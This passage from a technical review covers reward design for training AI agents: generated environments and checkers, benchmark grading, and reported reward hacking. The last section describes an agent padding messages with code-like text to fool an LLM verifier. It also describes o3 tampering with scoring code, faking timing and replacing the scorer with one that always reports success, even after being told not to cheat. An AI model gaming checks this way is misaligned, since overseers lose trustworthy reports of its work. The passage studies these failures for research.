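| | Untrained | Trained without the judge (two runs) | Trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry score | 0.374 | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.321 |
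| Judge's score | 0.005 | 0.008 and 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Drawings rejected | 3 to 13 | 1 and 2 | 11 |

Without the judge, the model learned to write valid code and draw something with the geometry of a bicycle, but not to draw a bird. Two equal circles, a bar between them and any blob above them earn full marks for geometry. OpenEnv points out that the model did exactly what it was rewarded for, since the judge had no part in the reward. The mistake was using the geometry score to measure the whole task.

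Adding the judge didn't help because the model was too weak to score points with it. Before training, the judge gave only 2 of the model's 24 drawings a score above zero, so its scores rarely distinguished one drawing from another. The same judge nearly always scored drawings by leading models above zero. OpenEnv therefore advises developers to measure how often the judge scores the untrained model's work above zero before they start training.

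OpenEnv also attributes the poor result with the judge to the smaller weight given to geometry. This can't be the main reason in plain GRPO, because plain GRPO cancels any rescaling of the reward. If the judge gives every drawing in a group zero, the smaller weight therefore has no effect. Only one run used the judge, so chance may have played a part.

Technical failures can also create false differences between runs. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes a painting project in which a painting scored zero if the scoring software timed out. If seven of eight paintings score 0.5 and the eighth times out, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, even if it is just as good. The project's developer changed the software to leave timed-out paintings out of the group.

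### Credit that the agent has to pay back

Potential-based shaping is a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how close the task is to completion. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. If γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when the extra rewards are added up, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start).

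Suppose the potential in the lamp shop is 0 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has cancelled the right order, and 0 again when the conversation ends. An agent that cancels and stops gains 0.5 then loses it, for a total of 0. An agent that also refunds the card gains and loses the same 0.5 but keeps the reward of 1 for completing the task. The boat-race trick would fail too, because a loop that returns to the same state adds no net reward.

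The best policy stays the same if the potential depends only on the state, the extra reward uses the same discount factor as the main objective, and the potential is zero wherever a run can end. Every run of a task then gets the same extra total, −Φ(start), so the ranking of policies by expected reward can't change. The two-part score breaks the last condition because it lets the agent keep the 0.5 if it stops early.

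But plain GRPO cancels anything that adds the same total to every run, so a group of failures still provides no training signal. To separate failed runs by their totals, a developer has to let some keep more credit than others, which makes shortcuts possible.

Potential-based shaping can still help an algorithm that credits individual steps, because the agent receives the 0.5 at the moment it cancels the order. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a terminal, can credit steps this way. It uses a second model to predict future reward at each point, so it needs only one run per task rather than a group to compare. However, its reward is the number of checks passed, and an unfinished run keeps that reward, so T1 lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. ADMIRE and CodeLift lack it too, because they also leave some credit with failed runs.

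## Generated environments, tasks and checkers

Supporters of training on checkable tasks want many more of them, but writing them by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OSWorld's 369 tasks took about 1,800 person-hours, or nearly five hours each. In 2026, several teams had language models write such tasks instead.

A task for a computer-use agent consists of an instruction, a starting state (the files, orders or messages the agent will find) and a checker that scores the result. These parts have to fit together. If the instruction mentions a desk lamp that isn't in the shop's database, no agent can complete the task. An agent that issues a refund correctly will still fail if the checker looks for the refund in the wrong place.

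### Building a website with its own checks

Zhang and colleagues' system, InfiniteWeb, starts from a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a screenshot of a real web page whose style the new site should follow. A language model, GPT-5 in their experiments, then does the following:

1. It writes eight to ten tasks with definite goals, such as adding the first pair of wireless headphones under $200 with at least four stars to the cart.
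2. It works out what the site must store (products, carts, orders) and which functions the pages will share, so that an item added to the cart on one page appears on the next.
3. It fills the site with data that makes the tasks possible. If a task asks for a product under $50, the catalogue has to contain one.
4. It writes the functions and a set of tests, runs the tests and repairs whatever fails, up to eight times. On one site selling industrial equipment, nine of ten tests passed at first. The function for requesting a demonstration returned nothing, so the model rewrote it, and all ten passed.
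5. It writes the pages in the style of the screenshot.
6. It writes a checker for each task. The site's code records key events while the agent works, and the checker reads these records along with the stored data. An agent that wrote an order straight into the browser's storage, without using the shop, would still fail part of the check.

After eight repairs, 1.5% of the websites still failed a test. But these tests show only that a site works, and a working site can have a checker that scores runs wrongly. People therefore reviewed 100 tasks and their checkers, and approved 95. That result is consistent with a fault rate of about 2% to 11%.

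The untrained UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 7.4% on InfiniteWeb's tasks, compared with 24.5% on OSWorld. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that their tasks are harder. Broken tasks would also lower the score, but the human review suggests they explain little of the difference.

### How a wrong checker gets through

People also write faulty checks, as OpenAI's audits of software tests found. Generated checkers carry a further risk, because a model can build the same misunderstanding into the site, the task and the checker, making them consistent with one another. The model may also repeat a mistake across thousands of tasks, which gives a policy many chances to learn to exploit it.

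An example from Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, shows how easily a fault can arise. Their system, GUI-Genesis, builds a small web copy of a phone app for each task, with the checker inside. For the task "order a beef burger without onions", they describe a reward of

r = α × [the cart contains a burger] + (1 − α) × [the cart contains no onion]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With α = 0.5, a burger with onions earns 0.5, as they intended. But an empty cart contains no onion either, so an agent that does nothing also earns 0.5. Rewarding the share of software tests passed had the same weakness.

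The formula is only an illustration, and the system's real checkers may be more careful. The system's tests could still miss this kind of fault. The model rereads its own code, then writes a script that completes the task correctly and confirms that the reward is given. Because the script takes only the correct path, it doesn't test what reward an agent would get for leaving the cart untouched.

In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) test both the starting state and a correct final state of each task. (They are a different team from the one that trained an agent in the simulated shop.) One AI agent writes the code that produces the two states, and a second agent writes the checker. The second agent can inspect both states but not the first agent's code, because an agent that does both jobs tends to write a checker that repeats the steps it used to construct the states.

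A task passes this stage if both pieces of code run, the checker gives exactly 0 to the starting state and exactly 1 to the final state, and it avoids a list of shortcuts, such as awarding points merely because a file exists. The two agents have five rounds to meet these conditions.

The burger formula would fail at once, but a subtler fault could pass, because two states can't show how a checker treats the other outcomes an agent might reach. In the lamp shop, a checker that reads only the order's status gives 0 and 1, as required, but would also pass run 3, in which the customer never gets her refund. A checker that accepts only one of the two permitted reasons for cancelling could also give 0 and 1, but would reject every agent that recorded the other reason.

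CUA-Gym therefore has two more filters. Several language models first review each task and vote on it. This vote removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each remaining task several times, and both the checker and a vision judge score the attempts. If the two scores differ too much, the second agent must revise the checker. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks, mostly ones that Claude never solved or that were trivial for it, and left 32,112. Together the filters discarded 12% of the tasks that reached them, in addition to those that had already failed in the five rounds.

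Dropping unsolved tasks removes those that are merely too hard for Claude along with the broken ones, because the two look the same. As a result, the collection can't go far beyond what Claude can already do. GUI-Genesis has an advantage because its model can see the app's code when it writes the test script, so the script can prove that a task is possible even if no agent could solve it from the screen. Cao and colleagues found cases in which a model built a working app and then failed to navigate it.

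### Repairing checkers with a judge's help

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks, files and checkers but uses 33 existing desktop programs instead of copies. For each program, a model writes a library of queries that read the program's exact state, such as the contents of a spreadsheet cell or the browser's history. The queries get this information from the program's interfaces, databases or saved files, and the model tests them on the running program. Each task then combines about seven checks.

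The team looked for remaining faults by having a strong agent carry out 450 simple tasks and scoring each run with both the checker and a model evaluator. The two scores differed on 159 runs, and the checker was wrong in 76 of them. So about 17% of the generated checkers were wrong on simple tasks, even though the queries had already passed their tests. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76 faulty checkers in at most three rounds.

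The team also compared the generated checkers with human judgments on 120 runs. The checkers agreed with people on about 85% of runs before the repairs and 94% after them. A language-model judge using the same criteria agreed with people on 95 runs, or 79%. The checkers therefore led the judge by only six points before the repairs, which added another nine. The repairs began with a model's objections, so they would have missed errors that the checker and the model evaluator shared.

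This comparison covers only tasks that code could fully check. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that had at least one criterion code could not fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes. They had also generated tasks with a preference for outcomes that the queries could read. The judge did worst when the evidence was tiny or off the screen, for example when an agent typed two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

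The table compares the four systems. The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't rank the systems.

| System | What models generate | How the team tests the checkers | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteWeb | Websites, data, tasks and checkers | People review 100 tasks | 5 of 100 tasks |
| GUI-Genesis | One small app per task, with its checker | The model rereads its code and runs a script of the correct steps | 17% of apps, which the team kept |
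| CUA-Gym | 94 web applications, plus tasks and checkers for these and 16 desktop programs | Scores of 0 and 1 at the two ends, votes by models, attempts by Claude | 12% of tasks at the last two filters, which the team dropped |
| OpenComputer | Tasks, files and checkers for 33 existing programs | Tests on the real program, 450 runs scored by a model, 120 labelled by people | 17% of checkers on simple tasks, most of them repaired |

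Cao and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which GUI-Genesis apps were used for training. They write that only apps that pass the script enter the training pool, but also that they kept the last version of apps that failed all five attempts, so that every agent would train on the same tasks. About 194 of the 1,118 apps failed all five attempts, counting the apps used for testing.

### Code scores against a vision judge

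Cao and colleagues also compared their checkers with a vision judge on 2,000 end states from the generated apps, 1,000 that the judge had failed and 1,000 that it had passed. The checkers gave 75% of the failed states a score between 0 and 0.6, and more than 75% of the passed states a score above 0.8.

The two graders broadly agreed, but up to a quarter of each group fell outside the expected range. Nobody labelled these states by hand, so the comparison can't show which grader was right when they differed. The judge's verdicts also determined which states entered the sample, so the result is weak evidence of how often the two would disagree in ordinary training.

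A second comparison is more useful because it includes training. Cao and colleagues trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same generated apps, using the checker's score as the reward for one and the judge's verdict for the other. They trained a third copy with the judge's verdicts in the real apps, which are services inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. People then decided whether each agent succeeded on 149 new tasks in the real apps. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

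| Training | Successes in real apps (of 149) | Generated tests: checker | Generated tests: judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 38.9% | 63.8% |
| Real apps, judge | 61 | 44.3% | 63.8% |
| Generated apps, judge | 62 | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Generated apps, checker | 63 | 49.0% | 71.8% |

The checker-trained agent led by only one task, though Cao and colleagues treat this as confirmation that code gives a better training signal. Wan and colleagues ran a similar comparison of judged and rule-based rewards on OSWorld, which appeared five months later, and neither study found a clear advantage for code. The apps that failed their own tests may have put the code reward at a disadvantage, since a judge can still score a run when the checker is broken.

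In the generated tests, the judge passed far more runs than the checker. Cao and colleagues attribute this gap to false positives by the judge, which fits the lenient judges in other studies. They give the example of a ride-booking task in which the judge missed that the agent had chosen the wrong stops. But training on the judge's verdicts didn't widen the gap, which was 25 points for the untrained agent and 22 for the agent trained on the judge in the generated apps. There is therefore no sign that this agent learned to fool the judge.

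### Gains on real websites and programs

An agent can improve on generated tasks by learning patterns particular to the model that wrote them, so a benchmark that somebody else built is a better test. The table gives success rates on tests outside the generated environments. In Weblica, Kar and colleagues trained on recorded and generated websites, but they used GPT-4o as the judge.

| System and model | Tasks used in training | Test | Before | After |
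|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteWeb, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 600 | OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| | | Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| | | MobileWorld (phones) | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GUI-Genesis, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 969 | Real WeChat apps | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| CUA-Gym, Qwen3.5-35B | 10,858 | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| | | WebArena (private copies of sites) | 40.8% | 44.5% |
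| CUA-Gym, Qwen3.5-397B | 10,858 | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| | | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Weblica, Qwen3-VL-8B (judge) | 20,000 | Average of three live-web benchmarks | 24.8% | 35.6% |

Every agent improved on every outside test. Wei and colleagues did not train an agent on OpenComputer, so it is still unknown how useful its more carefully audited checkers are for training.

The InfiniteWeb result is the most surprising because the agent practised only on websites but improved on desktop programs and phones. Zhang and colleagues compared runs before and after training to find out why. Asked to install Spotify, the untrained agent searched for it and declared the task done. The trained agent clicked the install button, entered the password and waited for the installation to finish, habits that are useful in almost any program.

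The same team repeated the training on 600 tasks from websites that Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, generated with the same underlying model. Success rose by only 0.7 points on OSWorld and fell by 1.3 points on MobileWorld. The Claude Code sites were smaller, averaging 4.9 pages against 12.6, and their pages were less consistent with one another. Generating many tasks is therefore not enough, although this experiment can't separate the effects of site quality and check quality.

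CUA-Gym's gains are the largest among the systems with checkers. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this didn't produce the gains. After imitation, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below its starting score. Wang and colleagues ran each of their largest experiments only once.

Their gains were smaller on WebArena, whose sites had no copies in the training set, than on OSWorld-Verified, which shares programs such as the LibreOffice spreadsheet with the training tasks. Results on OpenComputer are another reason not to rely on OSWorld alone. EvoCUA-8B, an open computer-use model, scored 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 10.9% of OpenComputer's tasks.

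Wang and colleagues also argue that more varied environments bring gains that more data can't replace. They trained a model to imitate Claude's successful runs. Spreading 3,000 runs over 80 environments instead of 10 helped modestly, and doubling the runs to 6,000 across the 80 environments helped much more. They didn't test 6,000 runs from the 10 environments, which they would need to do to support the claim. The evidence that more tasks help is firmer. In reinforcement learning, the agent trained on 12,000 tasks did better than those trained on 3,000 or 1,400, and InfiniteWeb's OSWorld score rose steadily from 200 tasks to 600.

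These results show that agents can train well in generated environments. Most of them give little evidence about the checkers themselves, because the checker-trained agents weren't compared with matching agents trained with a judge. Developers still have to decide how to score the environments they generate, and some use judges. Weblica's agent gained 10.8 points when trained with one. Weblica's sites keep their data in the browser's storage, where InfiniteWeb's checkers read it, so Kar and colleagues could have generated checkers for many of their tasks. Gym-Anything, which Wang and colleagues list among earlier collections, covers 193 environments and also uses a vision judge for scoring.

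### Generated bugs

Software tasks are easier to generate because the programs already exist. Wang and colleagues describe SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into real projects, either by having a language model rewrite a function or by altering the code mechanically. The agent has to fix the bugs, and unit tests check whether it succeeded. R2E-Gym turns past changes to a project into tasks.

When a task is made by inserting a bug into a project, the project's existing tests can serve as the checker. A test that passed before the bug was inserted and fails afterward detects the bug, and no model had to interpret what the user wanted. The tests may still be incomplete, so an incorrect repair could pass them. Inserted bugs may also differ from the ones programmers make, and a request for a new feature needs new tests.

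In SWE-smith and in SWE-Gym, a similar collection, each doubling of the number of tasks raised success by roughly the same amount, and success had not levelled off at tens of thousands of tasks. Among the projects of 2026, Endless Terminals generates command-line tasks and requires that some tests fail at the start and pass only after a correct solution, a check similar to CUA-Gym's. According to its title, SWE-Universe aims to scale such environments to millions. *RecreationWorld* (2026) extends the approach to agents that combine clicking with writing code, and reports initial evidence of gains on outside benchmarks for both skills.

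### How the copies differ from real sites

A generated site is simpler than the one it imitates. CUA-Gym's copies leave out login procedures, connections to other services, slow networks, limits on repeated requests and rare server failures. Weblica's generated sites have no server behind them. GUI-Genesis builds only the part of an app that the task needs, so it prompts the model to add distracting items next to the right one. Tasks sometimes took more steps in the real apps because of pop-ups and slow loading.

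CUA-Gym's checkers also read only the final state, so they can't distinguish a clean edit from one that destroyed data and recreated it. Destroying data does no harm on a copied site, but an agent that learned the habit there could damage a real company's records.

Only part of the improvement from training in generated environments carries over to real apps and websites. Training with GUI-Genesis's checkers raised success by 10.1 points in the generated test apps and 5.4 points in the real ones. In Weblica, the gain was 13.7 points on new generated sites and 10.8 on the live web.

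Greater realism hasn't clearly produced better agents. In GUI-Genesis, agents trained in generated apps did as well as those trained in the real apps. Kar and colleagues trained one agent on recordings of real websites and another on generated sites. The agent trained on generated sites did better on two of the three live benchmarks (39.2% against 35.3%, and 33.5% against 30.2%) and slightly worse on the third, a shopping benchmark (34.2% against 35.8%). A recording looks exactly like the original site but can replay only what someone captured, whereas a generated site can respond to new actions and save their results.

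*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that tries to keep both advantages. Its system explores a real website, rebuilds it as working software and has a separate verifier test the copy. When the verifier finds a fault, the system repairs the copy or returns to the original site for more material. It has produced 244 sites with 12,984 accepted tasks.

### What generation costs

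Generating an InfiniteWeb site costs about $1.93, or 19 to 24 cents per task, and takes about 20 minutes. The 1,118 GUI-Genesis apps cost $302 in total, or about 27 cents each. Neither figure includes human review, and having a strong agent attempt the tasks, as in CUA-Gym, would add to the cost.

Cao and colleagues estimate that GUI-Genesis saves more than $28,000 for every 12,000 runs, compared with training on real apps with a judge. Only $60 of that comes from replacing the judge, at their price of half a cent per verdict. The rest comes from not renting cloud-based phones at 17 cents a minute, so a developer could generate the apps, keep the judge and save nearly as much.

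Generated apps also respond faster, in 0.42 seconds per action instead of 4.81. But a whole run takes only about half as long, because the agent's computation takes up much of the time.

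## How much real work can be checked, and what carries over

Language models can generate thousands of checkable tasks, but only of the kinds that code can score. Whether those kinds are enough depends on how much useful work they cover and whether training on them also makes an agent better at work that code can't score.

### Checking a task one requirement at a time

The desk lamp order is neither checkable nor uncheckable as a whole, because the customer and the shop want several things from it.

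| Requirement | How to score it |
|---|---|
| $60 goes back to her card | Code reads the payment history |
| Her other orders stay as they were | Code compares the database before and after |
| The agent waits for her yes before cancelling | Code checks the order of events, but has to recognise a yes |
| The reply gives the right refund amount | Code searches the message for the figure |
| The reply is clear and considerate | A judge or a person reads it |

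*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a test built on errands much like this one. Code checks each simulated business's records for orders, charges and bookings. It also checks the log of tool calls to see, for example, whether the agent paid a fee before the user approved it. A program can therefore catch some lapses like the one in run 2, where the agent cancelled without asking. On the web errands, a model grades the rest, but only if every check has passed.

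*DolphinBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, splits requirements in a similar way. Code checks identifiers, numbers, dates and lists, while a judge assesses whether an email conveys a particular decision. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of 50 banking tasks, includes a constructed case in which every code check passes but the judge fails the documentation.

Any figure for the share of checkable work therefore depends on the counting rule. The lamp order counts as checkable if the refund is all that matters, but not if the tone of the reply matters too.

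### How 79 benchmarks grade work

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists the grading methods of 79 benchmarks for digital work. (This team is different from the CodeLift developers.) The table groups and counts those entries.

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | Code only | Code and a judge | Judge only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, data and science | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
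| Web, desktop, phone and general tools | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Customer service and business operations | 14 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Office documents and 3D design | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Finance, law and medicine | 17 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Professional work across several fields | 13 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| **All** | 79 | 40 | 15 | 22 | 2 |

Code alone grades about half of the benchmarks, but only one of the 13 that cover professional work across several fields. In finance, law and medicine, seven of the eight code-only benchmarks score an answer, such as a figure from a financial report or a billing code. Most of the benchmarks that use a judge require documents or long written answers. Whether code can grade a task seems to depend more on the form of the output than on the profession.

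These numbers count benchmarks, not tasks, and don't measure how common each kind of work is. The labels are also approximate. For example, Xu and colleagues label *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long desktop tasks, as code-only, although a model supplies part of its score.

### Similar sources, opposite inventories

How far an inventory reflects its builders is clearest from two large collections of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI project, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks they released, experts in the occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work and rank them. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, collected 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, and code scores most of them. (They are not the team behind *OSReward*.)

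Both teams used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked professionals for tasks from their own work. They grade differently largely because they wanted to measure different things. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted style, layout and relevance to count. Sun and colleagues accept only tasks with verifiable results, and they send a task back for redesign if the only proposed way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks correct.

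Redesigning a task so that code can check it can change the work involved. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it gives a checker nothing definite to measure. They accept reproducing an existing game because code can compare the maps, characters and events with the original, but an agent that learns to copy a game has not learned to design one.

Other professional tasks need no such change. In one, the agent simulates how plastic fills a mould, and code compares the resulting pressures, times and weights with reference values, allowing a 1% error. *Agents' Last Exam* shows that checkable tasks exist in a wide range of professions, but it can't show what share of those professions' work they make up.

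*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) avoids this selection by starting from O*NET's own task descriptions. It scores 17,893 tasks from 0 to 100 on how feasible they are to learn by reinforcement learning. About 44% score zero because they fail on physical feasibility, and the others average 52. The index combines several qualities and rates descriptions without anyone building the checks, so the average doesn't show what share of the remaining work can be checked.

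### Missing checks and impossible ones

A benchmark that uses a judge may contain many requirements that code could check. In *ShellBench* (2026), a judge grades 90 of 100 everyday tasks. In 77 tasks, the agent is asked to name the files it used, and the judge checks that it did. Code could do much of this by searching the answer for the file names. *APEX-Agents* (2026) uses a judge for every criterion in 480 professional tasks, so its grading method doesn't show which criteria need one.

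An expert's verdict can depend on flaws that a program could detect. In GDPval, some models' outputs lacked promised files or used the wrong format. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues changed the prompt. Code can easily detect a missing file or a wrong format, and could probably detect the squares.

Other qualities have no agreed standard for code to apply. GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a model judge on GDPval tasks instead of experts. In a consistency check, three models agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. The tasks were no easier to verify than before, and the models' agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes.

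*OSWorld 2.0* measures more precisely how much code can check, because it reports the share of the score that comes from a model judge. It has 108 tasks with an average of 27 checkpoints each, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The developers used code wherever they could, and the model judge accounts for 11.5% of the total score and at most half of any task's score. The judge is used to assess, for example, whether an edited image meets visual requirements or an email suits the situation.

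The developers asked the judge narrow yes-or-no questions. On a sample of 20 tasks, four models agreed with human labels on 93% to 98.5% of these questions. The gap between these figures and the 66% for GDPval's grader suggests that developers can grade some work more reliably by asking smaller questions. It doesn't show that either grader is better, because GDPval's had the harder job of choosing between whole pieces of work.

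The 11.5% understates how much computer work needs judgement, because *OSWorld 2.0* tightened the instruction or dropped the task when there were too many acceptable results for either method to handle. Code can also miss part of a requirement it is counted as checking. If a user asks for the shortest walking route and the checker looks only at the places along it, a driving route through the same places passes.

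### What training on correctness leaves out

A developer might hope that training on the part of a task that code can check will improve the rest. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested this on bug fixing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each with tests and a human-written fix.

When passing the tests was the only reward, the model fixed more bugs but tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. The human fixes usually changed very little. To review a rewrite, a programmer has to read the whole program instead of just a small change.

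Damani and colleagues then added a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish human fixes from the policy's. The reward becomes

reward = [passes the tests] × D

where the bracket is 1 or 0 and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix. A failed fix earns nothing, however human it looks.

If all eight fixes in a group pass, a pass-fail reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. But if the discriminator scores two small fixes at 0.8 and six rewrites at 0.1, the small fixes get an advantage of +1.73 and the rewrites get −0.58, so the policy learns to make smaller changes.

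This method raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone, and kept edits close in size to human ones. Training on the discriminator's score without the tests kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy, so both signals were needed to achieve both results.

The experiment is good evidence that training on tests can neglect a quality the tests don't measure. Here that quality was edit size, which code can check. Damani and colleagues measured it by counting the tokens inserted and deleted, and a developer could include that count in the reward. Demonstrations are more useful for qualities that nobody has listed, but they require thousands of examples of good work.

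The discriminator is also a learned grader and has some of the same risks. Because it trains alongside the policy, it can adapt to new tricks that a fixed reward model would miss. But training them together is less stable, and Damani and colleagues reduced the instability without eliminating it.

In a second experiment, the policy wrote short stories, and its main reward was a point each time Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite preferred its story to a human one. Damani and colleagues call this reward verifiable, but it is a judge reward by this report's definitions, so the result doesn't show whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

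It does show that a judge's reward can also leave things out. When the model was trained on the judge's preference alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost no human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the stories more varied. With it, the share that GPT-5.5 preferred to human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the share with the judge's reward alone. GPT-5.5 also labelled the tone and style, so human readers might label them differently.

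In the third experiment, the model solved arithmetic puzzles and returned both its solution and the file that tests it, so it could pass by altering the test file. Policies trained on the test result alone did this more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and a tenth of them cheated, so the method tolerated some bad examples. It would be less likely to help if cheating answers looked like honest ones.

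### Testing whether skills carry over

In all three experiments, the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. The experiments show what a reward misses within a task, but the case for training only on checkable tasks depends on gains carrying over to different, open-ended ones. DeepSeek's reasoning-focused training came closer to testing this, and it did little to raise scores on user-preference benchmarks. InfiniteWeb's agent improved on desktop programs after practising on websites, but both kinds of task were checkable.

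Gunjal and colleagues provide evidence in the other direction. They trained models on rubric scores in medicine and science, then tested them on HealthBench, which requires written answers, and GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions. Their best method beat training on a judge's single overall rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 53.5% would count as 7%.

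The multiple-choice test is scored with an answer key, so the models can't have raised their scores by appealing to a judge's preferences. But every model in that comparison had trained on judged rewards. The result suggests that models learn more from rubrics than from overall ratings, even when a checkable test measures the learning. It doesn't show whether they would have learned still more by training on checkable questions.

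Differences in scores between fields are weaker evidence, because they don't come from controlled training. On *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, at roughly 55% to 85%, and below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that training may have covered work close to coding far more than specialised professional work. That would be consistent with limited carry-over, but it doesn't obviously explain the high scores in agriculture, and the education tasks may have been harder.

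Success on short tasks is also weak evidence of success on long ones, even when code checks both. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of the longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. With partial credit, it scored 54.8% on the longer tasks. Better scores on the short tasks that are easiest to check could therefore overstate progress on a whole job.

To test carry-over directly, one could train one copy of a model on checkable tasks and another on judged open-ended tasks, with the same amount of compute, and compare their reports or advice. If a judge scored that comparison, the second copy could win by exploiting weaknesses that the training judge and the test judge share, as the policies that invented refusals did. Blinded experts would avoid this problem but would need a lot of time. Patwardhan and colleagues used nine expert comparisons per task for each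 model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

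## Reported cases of agents exploiting each kind of reward

Policies in several of the experiments above learned to exploit their graders, including CUAJudge and the GSM8K judge. Some developers have also published cases of exploitation they found while building and testing agents. They choose which cases to publish and rarely report how many training runs had no exploitation, so these cases show how graders fail, but not how often, or whether agents exploit judges more than checks.

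### Code-like answers that fooled a judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from training at Meta. The paper's benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a shop. In one task, the agent must add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.

For each task, annotators recorded the shortest series of "write" actions that solves it. A write action changes something or sends a message. The agent may read as much as it likes, but the verifier compares its write actions with the annotators' list:

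1. Code counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must match the list, so one extra message fails the run.
2. For each action on the list, the verifier looks for a matching action by the agent. Code compares values that must be exact, such as which email the agent answered. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares free text, such as the body of the email, with the annotator's version.
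3. Code checks that the agent had already done whatever the action depends on.
4. If the task sets a time, the action must fall between 5 seconds before it and 25 seconds after it.

The run succeeds only if every action on the list has a match. In the lamp shop, code would compare the order number and the $60, and the model would read only the messages. If the annotator had listed the question to the customer, the verifier would also fail run 2, where the agent cancelled without asking. However, the verifier fails a run that sends the right message through the wrong app, so each task has to make clear which app to use.

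The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, with a precision of 99% and a recall of 95%. When Llama 3.3 70B instead judged whole runs from a list of all the actions and criteria, it agreed with people 72% of the time, with a precision of 53%.

An early version of the verifier nevertheless failed as a training reward on search tasks, where the agent looks something up and sends the user the answer. That message is the only write action, so code has almost nothing to compare and the verdict depends on the model. The agent learned to fill its messages with code-like text, which grew more complex during training. In one example, the agent had to name the contact who shared the most events with the user. It sent what looked like instructions for counting the events, with no useful answer, and the model accepted the message.

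Froger and colleagues added a second question for the model, identical across tasks, about the message's style. This stopped the exploit in later experiments, and they saw no further reward hacking. They give no figures for the damage or for how long the fix worked.

The team could not have foreseen the exploit from the verifier's 99% precision, because the labelled runs came from agents that had not trained against the verifier. The team also tested the verifier by altering correct solutions in ways that should or should not change the verdict. They note that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated.

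### Agents that tamper with the scoring code

An agent can pass a programmatic check by interfering with the program that runs it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) collects examples from tests of software development and AI research, most of them involving o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to run almost instantly. In another task, o3 changed how the computer compares two results, so that any output counted as correct. In a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

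o3 earned no reward for any of this, because METR was testing the model and not training it. METR takes the behaviour as a sign that o3 had learned to cheat in training, since the tests probably resemble the training environments. That is plausible but indirect.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked at some point in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

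Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all the cases. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time. METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat on one task, but this made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. METR knows of only one similar case among the people who did the same tasks, even though they had a financial incentive to score well.

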